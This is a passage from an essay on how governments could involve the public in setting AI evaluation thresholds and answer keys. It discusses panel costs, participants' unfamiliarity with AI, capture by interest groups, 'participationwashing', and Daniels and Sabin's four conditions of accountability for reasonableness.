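Weval's contributors choose themselves, so a test on the platform could come from an experienced nurse or from a company that wants its chatbot to look good. They don't represent anyone, and no government has to act on their scores. But they can supply realistic items that a contractor wouldn't think of. An agency could check whether these items affect the results by running ten models on its own test and on a Weval test of the same subject. If the two tests ranked the models differently, the agency would have a reason to find out which one better predicts how the models do with real patients or pupils.

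A government could also combine the two projects' strengths by having a representative panel choose the subjects, people who work in those fields write the items, and specialists check the answers.

### Cost, ignorance and decoration

A panel on thresholds would take much less work than Singapore's challenge, where grading was the hardest part because IMDA had to find and train people who knew both the language and the culture. Paying 100 people €20 an hour for two eight-hour days would cost €32,000, less than 2 percent of the AI Office's €1.8 million budget for weapons tests. Recruitment, travel and expert speakers might multiply that cost several times, but the panel wouldn't have to meet again for every new model.

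A more serious objection is that most people know little about AI. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because their pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This may have excluded many people, since only 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. The sample matched the population by age and income but left out people who may encounter AI only when a hospital or public office uses it on them. Huang and colleagues recommend spending more time on explanation and discussion in communities with little experience of AI.

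The organisers can also ask easier questions. Few people could say whether a threshold should be 45 or 53, but many could compare missing one dangerous model in ten with delaying 19 additional harmless ones. Statisticians can then convert the answer into a threshold. To do this, they need decent estimates of how often each threshold would make these mistakes, and for weapons tests they often won't have them. They should tell the panel when the estimates are poor, because people may then want a larger safety margin.

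Organised interests are a problem for every method. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found that some groups praised the openness of the drafting but struggled with its speed and the technical knowledge it demanded. A company with a large policy team can cope with both. Random selection stops companies from filling a panel with their own staff, but they can still influence whoever runs it. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported a complaint that consultancies helping the Commission with the Code had conflicts of interest. A panel's organisers should therefore disclose their clients and let critics of the proposed test choose some of the speakers.

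Public participation can also be merely for show. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) warns AI developers about this "participationwashing" and recommends paying participants for their time. It also distinguishes three levels of participation: consulting people, letting them influence the product, and letting them help decide what the product is for. The Starter Kit's consultation was at the weak end of this scale, while the vote on stereotypes in Singapore gave participants real influence over the test.

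An agency can give a panel real influence by promising beforehand either to adopt its recommendation or to publish reasons for refusing. It shouldn't promise to adopt whatever the panel recommends, because a hundred randomly chosen people have no mandate from voters, and the agency will have to answer for the result after the panel disbands.

### Giving reasons for a disputed limit

Even after a good discussion, some people will think the threshold is wrong. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for some expensive treatments. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of saving one patient against cheaper care for many others. Daniels and Sabin argued that people could still accept a limit as legitimate if the process met four conditions, which they called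 "accountability for reasonableness". The health ministry could apply them to its 90 percent threshold for chatbots:

- **Publicity.** The ministry publishes the threshold and its reasons, including why it didn't choose 95.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant. "A higher threshold would leave rural patients without any chatbot" qualifies, but "it would exclude a company that employs people in the minister's constituency" doesn't.
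- **Revision and appeal.** Patients and developers can challenge the threshold, and the ministry reconsiders it when new evidence arrives.
- **Enforcement.** A court, auditor or other body makes sure that the ministry meets the other three conditions.

The American threshold for covered frontier models fails the first condition. Officials could partly meet it without publishing the number by explaining their reasons, for example how they weighed missed dangers against false alarms. The European rules do better on appeals, at least for developers, but the Commission hasn't explained in them why it left out Uuk's proposal to publish summaries of test results.

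None of the four conditions requires the public to take part. A committee of pharmacists could meet them all by explaining itself well and answering objections. A panel is still useful because it can raise reasons the pharmacists would have missed. For example, a patient with poor eyesight might point out that she often mistypes the names of her medicines and that the items don't allow for this.

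The second condition is hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as a reason. Some parents might object to the contraception item because their religion forbids contraception. Parents of other faiths may not accept that as a reason for an official answer key, but they might accept "parents should know what a chatbot tells their children about sex". If the ministry considers only that argument, it asks religious parents to leave out what matters most to them, but if it considers the religious objection, it has to decide whose religion counts. Daniels and Sabin's standard is therefore easier to apply to a threshold, where people mostly accept the same reasons but weigh them differently, than to an answer key on a moral question.
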